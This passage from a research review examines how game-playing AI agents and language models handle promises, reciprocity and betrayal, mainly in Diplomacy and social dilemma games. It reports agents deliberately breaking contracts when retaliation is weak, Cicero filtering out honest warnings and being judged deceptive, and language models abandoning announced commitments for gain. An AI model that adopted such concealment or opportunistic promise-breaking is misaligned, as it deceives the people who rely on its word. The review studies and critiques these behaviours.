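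DORA's training probably explains this. It trained with copies of itself, and a copy that was attacked had no reason to retaliate if it would score more by fighting someone else. DORA could therefore learn that some attacks had few consequences for the attacker. A person might give up several centres to stop the attacker from gaining, which DORA would not expect. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't measure how much this contributed to DORA's poor results with people. Unfamiliar conventions and tactical mistakes may also partly explain them.

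Both agents seem to have lost games because they did not account for retaliation, yet SearchBot still outranked about 98% of the players on the website. One reason is that its tactics were strong, as Goff acknowledged even in games where he criticised its strategy. The format also helped, because players could not talk to each other about a treacherous neighbour, and SearchBot's anonymity kept them from holding its past games against it. Goff noted that whether a player is attacked early is largely luck in no-press games, whereas players who can negotiate have much more control over it.

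A high rank also doesn't show how much better SearchBot could have done. Gray and colleagues don't report how many of its 57 losses followed an attack on a needed ally. In the later tests of programs including Diplodocus, SearchBot averaged 7%. A similar agent with a newer network averaged 14%, about half of Diplodocus's average. Better prediction of how people react may account for some of that gap, but Diplodocus also evaluated positions more accurately.

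### Reciprocity towards a known machine

People in these games didn't know which player was the machine, so they presumably treated it like anyone else, but they may behave differently when they know. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments with money at stake in which people cooperated less with machines than with other people, a gap termed the machine penalty. In one of these experiments, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) found people keen to exploit benevolent AI. Human drivers are also more likely to refuse right of way to a self-driving car than to another person. Giving machines faces or emotional expressions has had little effect. Hiding that they are machines can reduce the gap, but it deceives people.

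Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's behaviour could close the gap instead. In their experiment, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 70 points and mutual defection 40. A player who defected against a cooperator got 80, and the cooperator got 10. In every round, each player sent their partner two messages before choosing.

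The partners were either other participants or agents based on the language model GPT-4. The agents had one of three personas, which differed only in a short description in the prompt:

- **Cooperative** agents aimed to maximise their partner's payoff as well as their own.
- **Selfish** agents cared only about their own payoff.
- **Fair** agents aimed to maximise their own payoff but also cared about fairness and their partner's payoff, though less than about their own.

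Half the participants knew whether their partners were people or machines. The other half knew only that their partners might be either, though on average they guessed correctly. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often people cooperated with each kind of agent than with other people.

| Partner | Participants who were told | Participants who weren't told |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair agent** | 3.8 | 2.2 |
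| **Cooperative agent** | 16.9 | 6.3 |
| **Selfish agent** | 26.5 | 12.5 |

The gap for fair agents was not statistically significant in either group, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these agents overcame the machine penalty. Among participants who were told, the gaps for the other two agents were clearly significant. Among those who weren't told, the gap for cooperative agents was significant in one statistical test but not another.

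Self-interest can't explain why people cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, so defecting against them gained 10 points, worth 0.6 yuan. The fair agents sometimes defected, and defecting against a defector gained 30 points. If a fair agent cooperates 90% of the time, the average gain from defecting is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 points, so a payoff-maximiser would have slightly more reason to defect against the fair agent. Participants also had no reason to fear retaliation, because they never met the same partner twice.

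Wang and colleagues attribute the result to strong reciprocity. Like people, the fair agents were willing both to cooperate and to withdraw cooperation. They also occasionally broke their word. Participants rated the cooperative agents as the most trustworthy partners, at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for people. But they also rated the cooperative agents as less intelligent than fair agents or people. Across the three kinds of agent, people who thought their partners were intelligent cooperated more, while perceived trustworthiness made no clear difference. These are correlations, so they don't show that people exploited the cooperative agents because they thought them less intelligent.

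The best predictor of whether people cooperated was how much cooperation they expected from other participants in the same position. Those playing with fair agents expected the most. However, participants gave these estimates after the game, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others did too.

Wang and colleagues ran each version of the experiment in a single city, which leaves room for another explanation. Among participants who were told about their partners, those who played with fair agents were in Xi'an, and all the others were in Kunming. If students in Xi'an are more cooperative, that alone could have closed the gap. The gap for cooperative agents doesn't have this problem, because everyone in that comparison was in Kunming.

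Participants who weren't told provide a better comparison for the fair agents, since that group and the group with human partners were both in Xi'an. The gap between them was only 2.2 points. A gap could still exist even though none was significant. Among participants who were told, the 95% confidence interval for the gap reached 13 points. The experiment gives good evidence that people don't treat a known machine as they treat each other when it cooperates unconditionally, and weaker evidence that they do when it has a fair persona.

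### Fair trades and profitable trades

People also seem to follow fairness norms in bargaining games where they can't see how much the other side gains. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three players traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other colour, so they could gain by trading chips they valued less for chips they valued more. Each player made three offers, which the other two could accept or refuse. The 216 human participants kept the profit from one of their two games.

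Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept or refuse. The table shows the share of the largest possible total gain that each kind of group achieved in games with two, three or four colours.

| Group | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| **Bayesian agents** | 74–80% |
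| **People and GPT-4o** | 54–69% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 42–45% |

People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, and other language models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

People may swap equal numbers of chips because the rule is easy to follow when the values are hard to compare, and not only because it seems fair. They reported no more mental effort in games with more colours. When asked about their strategies, participants mentioned maximising profit 112 times and collaborating 56 times, though some said they wanted their trades to be fair.

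The Bayesian agents' success depended on playing with each other. Each agent assumed that the others would accept any trade that gained them something, which was true in these groups. An agent whose offer was refused therefore lost little more than a turn and learned something about the other players' values.

The same reasoning could go wrong with a person. Suppose a player values green chips at $0.50 and blue chips at $0.20, and a Bayesian agent offers one green chip for two blue ones. The player would gain $0.10 but refuses because two for one seems unfair. The agent concludes that each blue chip must be worth at least $0.25 to this player. It therefore rules out the true value, and its later offers will be based on that error.

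Qian and colleagues never mixed people with artificial players, so they didn't observe this mistake or measure how people treat machines. They suggest people might bargain harder once they realise a language model gives way easily, much as Wang and colleagues' participants took advantage of cooperative agents. They also warn that repeated dealings with agents that demand as much as they can get might weaken people's norms of fairness.

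## Promises, stated and implied

The same attack can be ordinary play or a betrayal, depending on what the attacker had led the victim to expect. Diplomacy players raise such expectations with both their words and their moves. An agent that doesn't track the expectations it has raised can't predict which of its attacks people will treat as betrayals.

### What makes conduct a promise

A player makes a promise by knowingly raising an expectation about their own future conduct, on which another player then relies. This is close to an account by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes in full. Under Scanlon's Principle F, a person A who has led B to expect something must do it, unless B agrees otherwise or A has a special justification, if four things are true:

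1. A raised the expectation voluntarily and intentionally.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of it.
3. A acted in order to give B this assurance, and has good reason to think it worked.
4. Both of them know all this, and each knows that the other knows. (Scanlon splits this into three conditions.)

The principle doesn't mention words, so conduct alone could satisfy it. It doesn't require reliance either. The course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (Pomona College, 2023) give Scanlon's example of a man who asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but breaking it would still wrong him. Other philosophers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, define a promise as an invitation to rely on someone, which means planning around what they will do. Reliance is the more useful test in Diplomacy because it often shows on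 the board, for example when a player moves armies away from a border.

A forecast also creates expectations. If Turkey opens every game by moving an army from Constantinople to Bulgaria, Austria can predict this and plan around it. But Turkey wasn't trying to assure anyone, so it can open differently without breaking its word.

A threat fails the second condition. Turkey may announce that it will take Serbia if Austria builds a third fleet, and Austria may take this seriously. But Austria doesn't want Turkey to carry out the threat, and won't complain if Turkey doesn't.

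A signal is evidence of what the sender intends now. If Austria supports Turkey in spring and changes its mind in summer, the signal was still accurate when Austria sent it. A promise, however, is supposed to hold even after the person who made it changes their mind.

This last difference is a problem for Scanlon's account. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, describes Jacob, a high school senior whose father fears he will enlist in a war. Jacob sincerely reassures him by giving his reasons for staying: he objects to the war, his shins hurt, and he is going to university with the love of his life. Then the relationship ends, a friend dies in battle, and Jacob decides to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob met all of Scanlon's conditions but doesn't owe it to his father to stay home, though he would if he had promised.

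If that is right, a promise requires more than assurance. In one family of theories, a promise is a deliberate act that gives the other person a right to what was promised. In another, it is a move in a shared practice whose rules make it binding. On either view, an empty border is a promise only if both players understand that it commits them, much as some players understand a convoy to Switzerland as an offer of a draw.

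### An ally attacks across an empty border

Suppose Turkey and Austria have been allies for three years. Turkey has kept its armies out of Bulgaria, and Austria has left Serbia empty and sent its armies to Italy. In spring Turkey moves an army into Bulgaria, and in autumn it takes Serbia. Whether Turkey has broken a promise depends on how the border came to be empty.

In one version, Turkey left Bulgaria because it needed the army against Russia, and never thought about Austria. Austria made a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

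In another, the two powers withdrew in turn, one army at a time. Each withdrawal was risky unless the other side continued. Turkey meant to reassure Austria, knew that Austria wanted this, and watched the Austrian armies leave. This meets Scanlon's conditions about as well as silent conduct can, and it is the clearest case of an implicit promise. The promise is still vague because neither player indicated how long the arrangement lasts or whether it covers Greece. Even stated agreements can leave such gaps. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample message in which Austria offers to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia as demilitarised zones if Germany will do the same, but doesn't mention an end date.

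In the third, harder version, Turkey left to fight Russia, then noticed that Austria was relying on the empty border and let it go on doing so. Turkey didn't mean to create the expectation, but it benefited from it. Scanlon has weaker principles for people who mislead others without promising anything. According to the Pomona College notes, such a person can either warn the other party or compensate them, whereas Principle F requires doing what the other party was led to expect.

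Everyone sees Turkey move into Bulgaria, so the move is a warning of sorts. But an Austrian army in Venice needs two turns to reach Serbia, and Turkey needs only one more. If Turkey waited in Bulgaria an extra turn, Austria could get back in time to block the attack, and Turkey would lose the advantage of surprise, which is probably why it attacked this way.

All three versions can lead to the same position with the same latest orders, which is all that Diplodocus sees.

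Diplomacy's rules also allow players to lie, and every player accepts this, so breaking a promise in the game may not be morally wrong. Players still hold each other to their word, and an agent has to understand this norm.

### Agreements, and agents that break them

Stated agreements are easier to study, because a program can compare them with the orders. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with no-press agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. They let these agents make contracts, each of which limits what two players may do on the next turn. If R is the set of actions a contract allows, an agent that keeps the contract chooses action a in R with probability

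π_R(a) = π(a) / Σ π(a′),

where π is its usual policy and the sum runs over the actions in R. Suppose Turkey would normally attack Austria with probability 40%, support it with 15% and hold with 45%. If a contract rules out the attack, Turkey supports with 25% and holds with 75%.

The researchers tested two kinds of contract. A Peace contract forbids each side to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. It is close to a stated version of the empty border, but it lasts one turn and would have let Turkey move into Bulgaria. The second kind fixes every order both players will give. Each agent proposes one such contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it made or received. Two agents make a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a greedy proposal is likely to fail because the other agent can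 choose a better one.

The agents find good contracts by simulating the next turn and using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. They would therefore choose a contract with gains of 2 and 3, whose product is 6, over one with gains of 4 and 1, whose product is 4.

When agents couldn't break their contracts, those that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones. With Peace contracts, they won at most 1.56 times as often.

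Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then acts as if it had not. A Conditional Deviator looks for the action that would benefit it most if its partner keeps the contract. In games with agents that always kept their contracts, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

The researchers tried two defences. Binary Negotiators make no more contracts with an agent that has broken one. Sanctioning Agents go further and choose the action with the highest value of

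V_own − α V_deviator,

where each V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α is 1. Suppose one action gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance and the deviator 20%, while another gives them 18% and 10%. The scores are 0 and 8 points, so the agent gives up 2 points of its own chances to take 10 from the deviator. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call this "an opponent with a grudge". The grudge lasts for the rest of the game, unlike anything DORA met in training.

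Refusing to negotiate reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but sanctions worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won much more often than Conditional Deviators.

The researchers also built a cleverer deviator, the Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is low enough. They tuned both thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents.

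| Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts fixing all orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Contracts it kept** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent** | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| **Average turn when it broke a contract** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of games with a breach** | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| **Games with a breach that it won** | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Retaliation can therefore make agreements almost completely reliable among agents that care only about winning. But measuring reliability by the share of contracts kept counts breaking a routine truce the same as a betrayal that decides the game. Kramár and colleagues point out that some human players also keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

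The arrangement is also fragile. Imposing sanctions lowers an agent's own payoff, so an agent that keeps learning may stop sanctioning others or start breaking contracts itself. The researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that repeated games or reputations might stabilise it.

### How Cicero turns plans into messages

People negotiate with sentences like "I'll probably leave you alone this year", not with contracts that a program can check. Researchers at Meta built Cicero to negotiate in ordinary English, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe how it connects its messages to its plans.

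The connection is an intent, a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. To learn which messages go with which intents, Cicero's language model needed examples from human games. The researchers couldn't simply pair each message with the orders that followed. If a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked it, the model would learn to deny an attack whenever it planned one. Players also change their plans after sending a message. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

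1. They trained an intent model to predict two players' orders from their conversation, using only cases in which a lie detector judged that the player was telling the truth about their orders.
2. The intent model labelled the messages in the human games with orders. It saw the conversation only up to the message in question, with an invented line of agreement added at the end. In a small test, 97% of the labels matched the content of the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.
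3. The language model learned to write each message from its label, the board and the conversation so far.

During a game, a planner based on piKL predicts what everyone will do and chooses Cicero's orders, which become its half of the intent. For the other half, Cicero picks the orders that help it most from those the other player is reasonably likely to give. It recomputes the plan each time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn.

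Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 83% when the model wrote without intents. Filters then remove some of the bad messages. One group of classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent. A third removes messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's planned orders. If Cicero were about to attack Austria, this filter would probably block a message that honestly announced the attack.

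Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Nobody told the players that one of their opponents was a program, and only one later mentioned suspecting it.

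### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". According to Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie*, Cicero's designers chose honesty because it is more common and more useful among strong players. In a Reddit Q&A, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero may choose a different move from one it has discussed, but doesn't intentionally lie to an opponent. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, as writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab".

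*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, rejects this. It requires an honest commitment to be sincere when made and kept afterwards, and gives examples of Cicero failing each requirement. In one, Cicero made a commitment that the survey calls premeditated deception. In another, playing Austria, it broke an agreement by attacking Russia, then explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. Cicero also gave a human player the impression that it had a girlfriend.

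*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive, but on different grounds. It judges deception by what a system causes others to believe, regardless of what its designers intended, and counts the filter that conceals hostile plans as part of the deception.

Cicero's design supports the claim of sincerity only for the current turn. The intent behind a message contains the orders Cicero plans for this turn, but orders for later turns come from a model that imitates people. If Cicero writes "I'll help you into Greece next year", it has no plan to do so, only a prediction of what a person might do. The design supports the sincerity of explanations even less. An intent contains only orders, so it doesn't ensure that the reason Cicero gives for attacking Russia is the real one.

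Cicero's messages do not bind its later orders either. When it chooses its final orders, it weighs its expected score against what people would probably do after the same conversation, with the weight on human behaviour, λ, set to 0.003. If people in its position would keep a promise 99% of the time, Cicero breaks it for a gain of more than 0.003 × log 99 = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points of the final score. That weight is thirty times as large as in Diplodocus, but a single supply centre can be worth more than 1.4 points.

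Cicero is therefore a little like Jacob, who was sincere when he spoke and later changed his mind. But Jacob could have warned his father before enlisting, whereas Cicero's filter would tend to block a warning to an ally it was about to attack, because the ally would then defend itself. Meta's description is fair if honesty means stating one's current plan or keeping quiet about it. The criticism is right by the standard people apply to promises, which covers what the speaker does afterwards.

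Cicero also had little reason to protect its reputation during a game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't model how its messages would affect relationships over the long term. According to Brown and colleagues, the games ended after 1908, so nobody could retaliate for a last-turn betrayal.

### What people made of Cicero's word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Unlike the players in Meta's study, these people knew they would play against a program. They marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies. They also entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed their minds.

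A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. For each of the seven powers, copies also finished with more supply centres on average than people did.

The researchers looked for broken commitments by training a program to extract promised orders from messages, then comparing those with the final orders. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient gave a suggested order that wasn't in their original plan.

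| Sender and recipient | Messages that seemed to be lies | Messages followed by a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cicero to people** | 14.4% | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| **People to people** | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| **People to Cicero** | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |

People thought Cicero lied twice as often as human players did, although it seems to have broken its commitments half as often. The second figure is uncertain because only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real. The program also missed vaguer promises that didn't mention a particular order, such as when a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero but deceived it.

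People could usually tell which players were Cicero by the end of a game. They may have distrusted it because it was a machine, much as people cooperate less in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they know they're playing a machine. This distrust could partly explain why Cicero was weak at persuasion. People also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge.

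Conversation did little for Cicero in games with its own copies. In 180 such games, three copies could communicate and four could not. The most useful form of communication, limited to messages about orders, gave a copy 0.2 more supply centres, and the true effect could well be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gave it 2.8 more. By contrast, Kramár's agents gained a great deal from negotiation when they could fix each other's orders in a binding contract. Cicero's success with people therefore probably owes more to its tactics than to its conversation, though we can't tell from games among copies how much its messages helped there.

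### Language models that break their word

Cicero was built for one game. General-purpose language models can also make promises, and researchers have tested whether they keep them.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a set of one-round games with three to five players. They showed each model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked what it would really do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

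Some of these departures were harmless. In one game, a player who volunteers gets nothing, and a player who doesn't gets $1 as long as somebody else volunteers. If all three players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out, gain $1 and cost the others nothing. When a model could gain by backing out without hurting the group, it did so 73% of the time.

Other departures were selfish. In a three-player version of the common pot, each player has 5 tokens, and the pot grows by half before they split it equally. If everyone has announced a contribution of 5, a player who keeps their word gets 7.5. A player who contributes nothing gets 10, and the others drop to 5. When a model could gain at the group's expense, it did so 38% of the time.

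However, the researchers, not the models, wrote these announcements, so that every model would face the same choices. By Scanlon's conditions they aren't promises, since the model didn't voluntarily raise any expectation. Shi and colleagues argue that a model which breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too, but their experiment doesn't test this. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payoff, and the game lasted only one round, so no one could retaliate. The experiment shows that a bare announcement does little to restrain a model with these instructions.

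When a model acted against its own announcement, its explanation usually didn't mention this. The researchers take the omission as a sign that the models pursued payoffs without reflection. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have left the announcement out because of that limit.

In Diplomacy, models can make their own promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets language models play the full-press game without special training. The study tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in the negotiations, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. The table shows the rates by type. A defence promise is a pact not to attack, and a neutrality promise is a pact not to interfere.

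| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| **Mistral Small** | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| **Qwen3** | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| **Kimi K2** | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises restrict them most, and break those. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and with the original prompts 59% of Mistral Small's orders were for a unit to stay where it was. A promise of support requires an order that exactly matches another player's move. The models in the main comparison gave invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time, so some of the broken promises must have been mistakes. The judges were also unreliable, agreeing only moderately when the researchers repeated the judgement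 on 50 messages. Newer models may do better, but a study of their honesty would still need to distinguish promises broken deliberately from those broken by mistake.

### Obligation or prediction

None of these agents treats an implied promise as an obligation. The closest equivalent is the binding contract in Kramár and colleagues' first experiment, which removes the forbidden actions from an agent's options, however much it would gain from them. But a contract has to be stated, and it expires after one turn. Three years of peace between Austria and Turkey would take six separate contracts, and keeping the first five would not oblige either agent to agree to the sixth.

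Cicero represents a promise as a change in what people would probably do next. If people usually keep such a promise, Cicero is more likely to keep it. If they usually break it in the last year of a game, this effect disappears. A promise in Cicero therefore differs from an obligation, which doesn't weaken because other people ignore theirs.

Predicting other players' expectations more accurately wouldn't solve this. Suppose Turkey can tell exactly how much Austria relies on the empty border. As that reliance grows, Austria keeps fewer armies near Serbia and Turkey gains more by attacking. An agent that uses its prediction only to raise its own score will treat Austria's trust as a reason to attack. To treat the promise as an obligation, it would have to count that trust as a reason not to attack.

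One way to build this in would be to choose the action that maximises

V_own(a) − β L(a),

where L(a) is what the other player loses by having relied on the agent and β is the weight the agent gives to this loss. If taking Serbia gains Turkey 6 points and costs Austria 8 because it sent its armies away, Turkey attacks when β is 0 but not when β is 1. A timely warning would reduce L, since Austria could bring its armies back. The agent would also need a record of how the border became empty, so that L counts only expectations it had knowingly raised or left uncorrected.

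Even this agent would fail in a case that Scanlon discusses, the Profligate Pal, who has broken so many promises that his friends no longer expect him to keep them. It seems that he should still keep the next one. Similarly, if Austria stopped trusting Turkey and kept its armies at home, L would be zero, and the agent would give Turkey's promise no weight.

Language models could in principle do better, because they can write down that a truce exists and why. The software from Duffy and colleagues gives each model a private diary and asks it to rate the other powers from enemy to ally. In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored clearly higher than Kimi K2, but with messages the two scored about the same. The researchers suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. That would be a sign of something like obligation, but they didn't test this explanation,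 and their promise tracker covered only messages.

A direct test would put an agent next to an undefended ally and vary whether the agent had encouraged the ally to leave the border open and whether the ally could still retaliate. An agent that keeps its word only to avoid retaliation should attack whenever the ally is too weak to retaliate, as the Learned Deviator did. If an agent attacked less often after encouraging the ally, even when the ally could not retaliate, that would be evidence that it treated the open border as a promise.

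## Reciprocity and reputation among language model agents

Large language models learn from text in which people return favours, hold grudges and explain why a betrayal was unfair. They may therefore have learned human norms of reciprocity without the special training that earlier agents needed. Researchers test this by having models play the games that economists use to study people. The prompt gives the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model outputs its next move.

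### Direct reciprocity between two players

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 play 1,224 ten-round games. The models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in games where players had to coordinate on an outcome less favorable to one of them.

GPT-4's high scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not show skill at cooperating. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points, mutual defection earned each 5, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 while the cooperator earned nothing. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a partner that always cooperated. But when a partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in those nine. It scored 90 and its partner 10. If it had forgiven the partner immediately, it would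 have scored 72 and the partner 82. Defecting earned GPT-4 more only because the partner never retaliated.

Rewording the prompt made little difference. But when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, as people do when they hear this. When told that this partner would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds.

The main coordination test was Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as the choice between two allies over Rumania. Each player prefers a different option. If both choose the same one, the player who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. People often take turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 still chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and the partner 3.5, while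 taking turns would have given each of them 8.5. GPT-4 could predict the partner's moves, so it seems to have recognised the convention without following it. It coordinated better when the prompt made it write down a prediction before choosing.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models released between 2024 and early 2026. The table shows how often four of them cooperated, given their partner's move in the previous round.

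| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first two models behave roughly like tit-for-tat, but they differ in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, so neither model matches them. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned about the end of the game.

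Affonso's overall cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but they are harder to compare because the models faced different opponents. The most advanced models played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and played each strategy just once per game, while the smaller models also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will have a lower rate if its partners cooperate less.

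Comparisons among the smaller models avoid this problem. They show large changes between generations, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Generous and extortionate partners

An extortionate strategy exploits its partner without always defecting. It cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, but takes the larger share of whatever the pair gain over mutual defection. A generous strategy accepts the smaller share when the pair don't fully cooperate. People tend to cooperate with generous partners and resist extortionate ones, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

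Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small models from 2024 and 2025 against generous and extortionate partners over 30 rounds. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On average, these three cooperated 29 percentage points more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones, though the difference ranged from 2 points for Olmo 3 to 53 for Qwen3-8B. The other two cooperated about equally with both.

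The reasoning models' written reasoning shows one reason they sometimes failed to cooperate. Qwen3-8B often compared only the average payoffs in the next round, where defecting always earns more. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total. The difference in Qwen3-8B's cooperation between the two kinds of partner rose from 53 to 80 points, mainly because the model kept cooperating with generous partners. The model could apparently reciprocate but did not always look far enough ahead to do so.

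Jung and colleagues treat cooperation with an extortionate partner as a weakness, but their extortionate partners followed fixed rules, and a player earns the most from such a partner by cooperating. A player who refuses gives up points to keep the partner from taking the larger share, like someone who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game. The test is therefore better at measuring how closely a model resembles people than how well it plays.

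### Contributing to a group

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested whether groups of models contribute less and less in repeated public goods games, as groups of people usually do. Only one of the twelve models reproduced this decline. A simple program that contributes conditionally also reproduced it, with contributions falling from 48% of its money to 7%. The models behaved more like people when they only had to coordinate, with ten of the twelve forming shared conventions.

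The study also found that every model cooperated either much more than people do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, or not at all. Affonso found several models within the human range, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 39%, so this result must depend partly on the games and partners.

Reasoning may make free-riding more likely. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2025 public goods experiment in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated far less than some conventional models. Among models from late 2025, this contrast has largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told models to maximise their own points in four one-round social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, and Gemini did so with its reasoning turned on or off. Only GPT-4o,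 from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Defection is the correct response to that instruction in a one-round game, so these results don't show how the models would treat a partner they expected to meet again.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) separates cooperation from its incentives more clearly, using a game based on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

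If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. These payoffs are equal when the risk p is 1/2, so the group does best by contributing exactly enough to reach the target if p is higher, and by contributing nothing if it is lower. In an earlier experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

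Huynh and colleagues chose five models that a company might use to run many agents at once, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They are newer than most models in this research, though not the strongest available in late 2026. Six copies of the same model played together. Four of the models contributed about 20 units each at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 contributed about 35. Most models also contributed when there was no risk, although this could not help anyone.

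The original prompt didn't give the models a goal. In another version, Huynh and colleagues removed the climate story and told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
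| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
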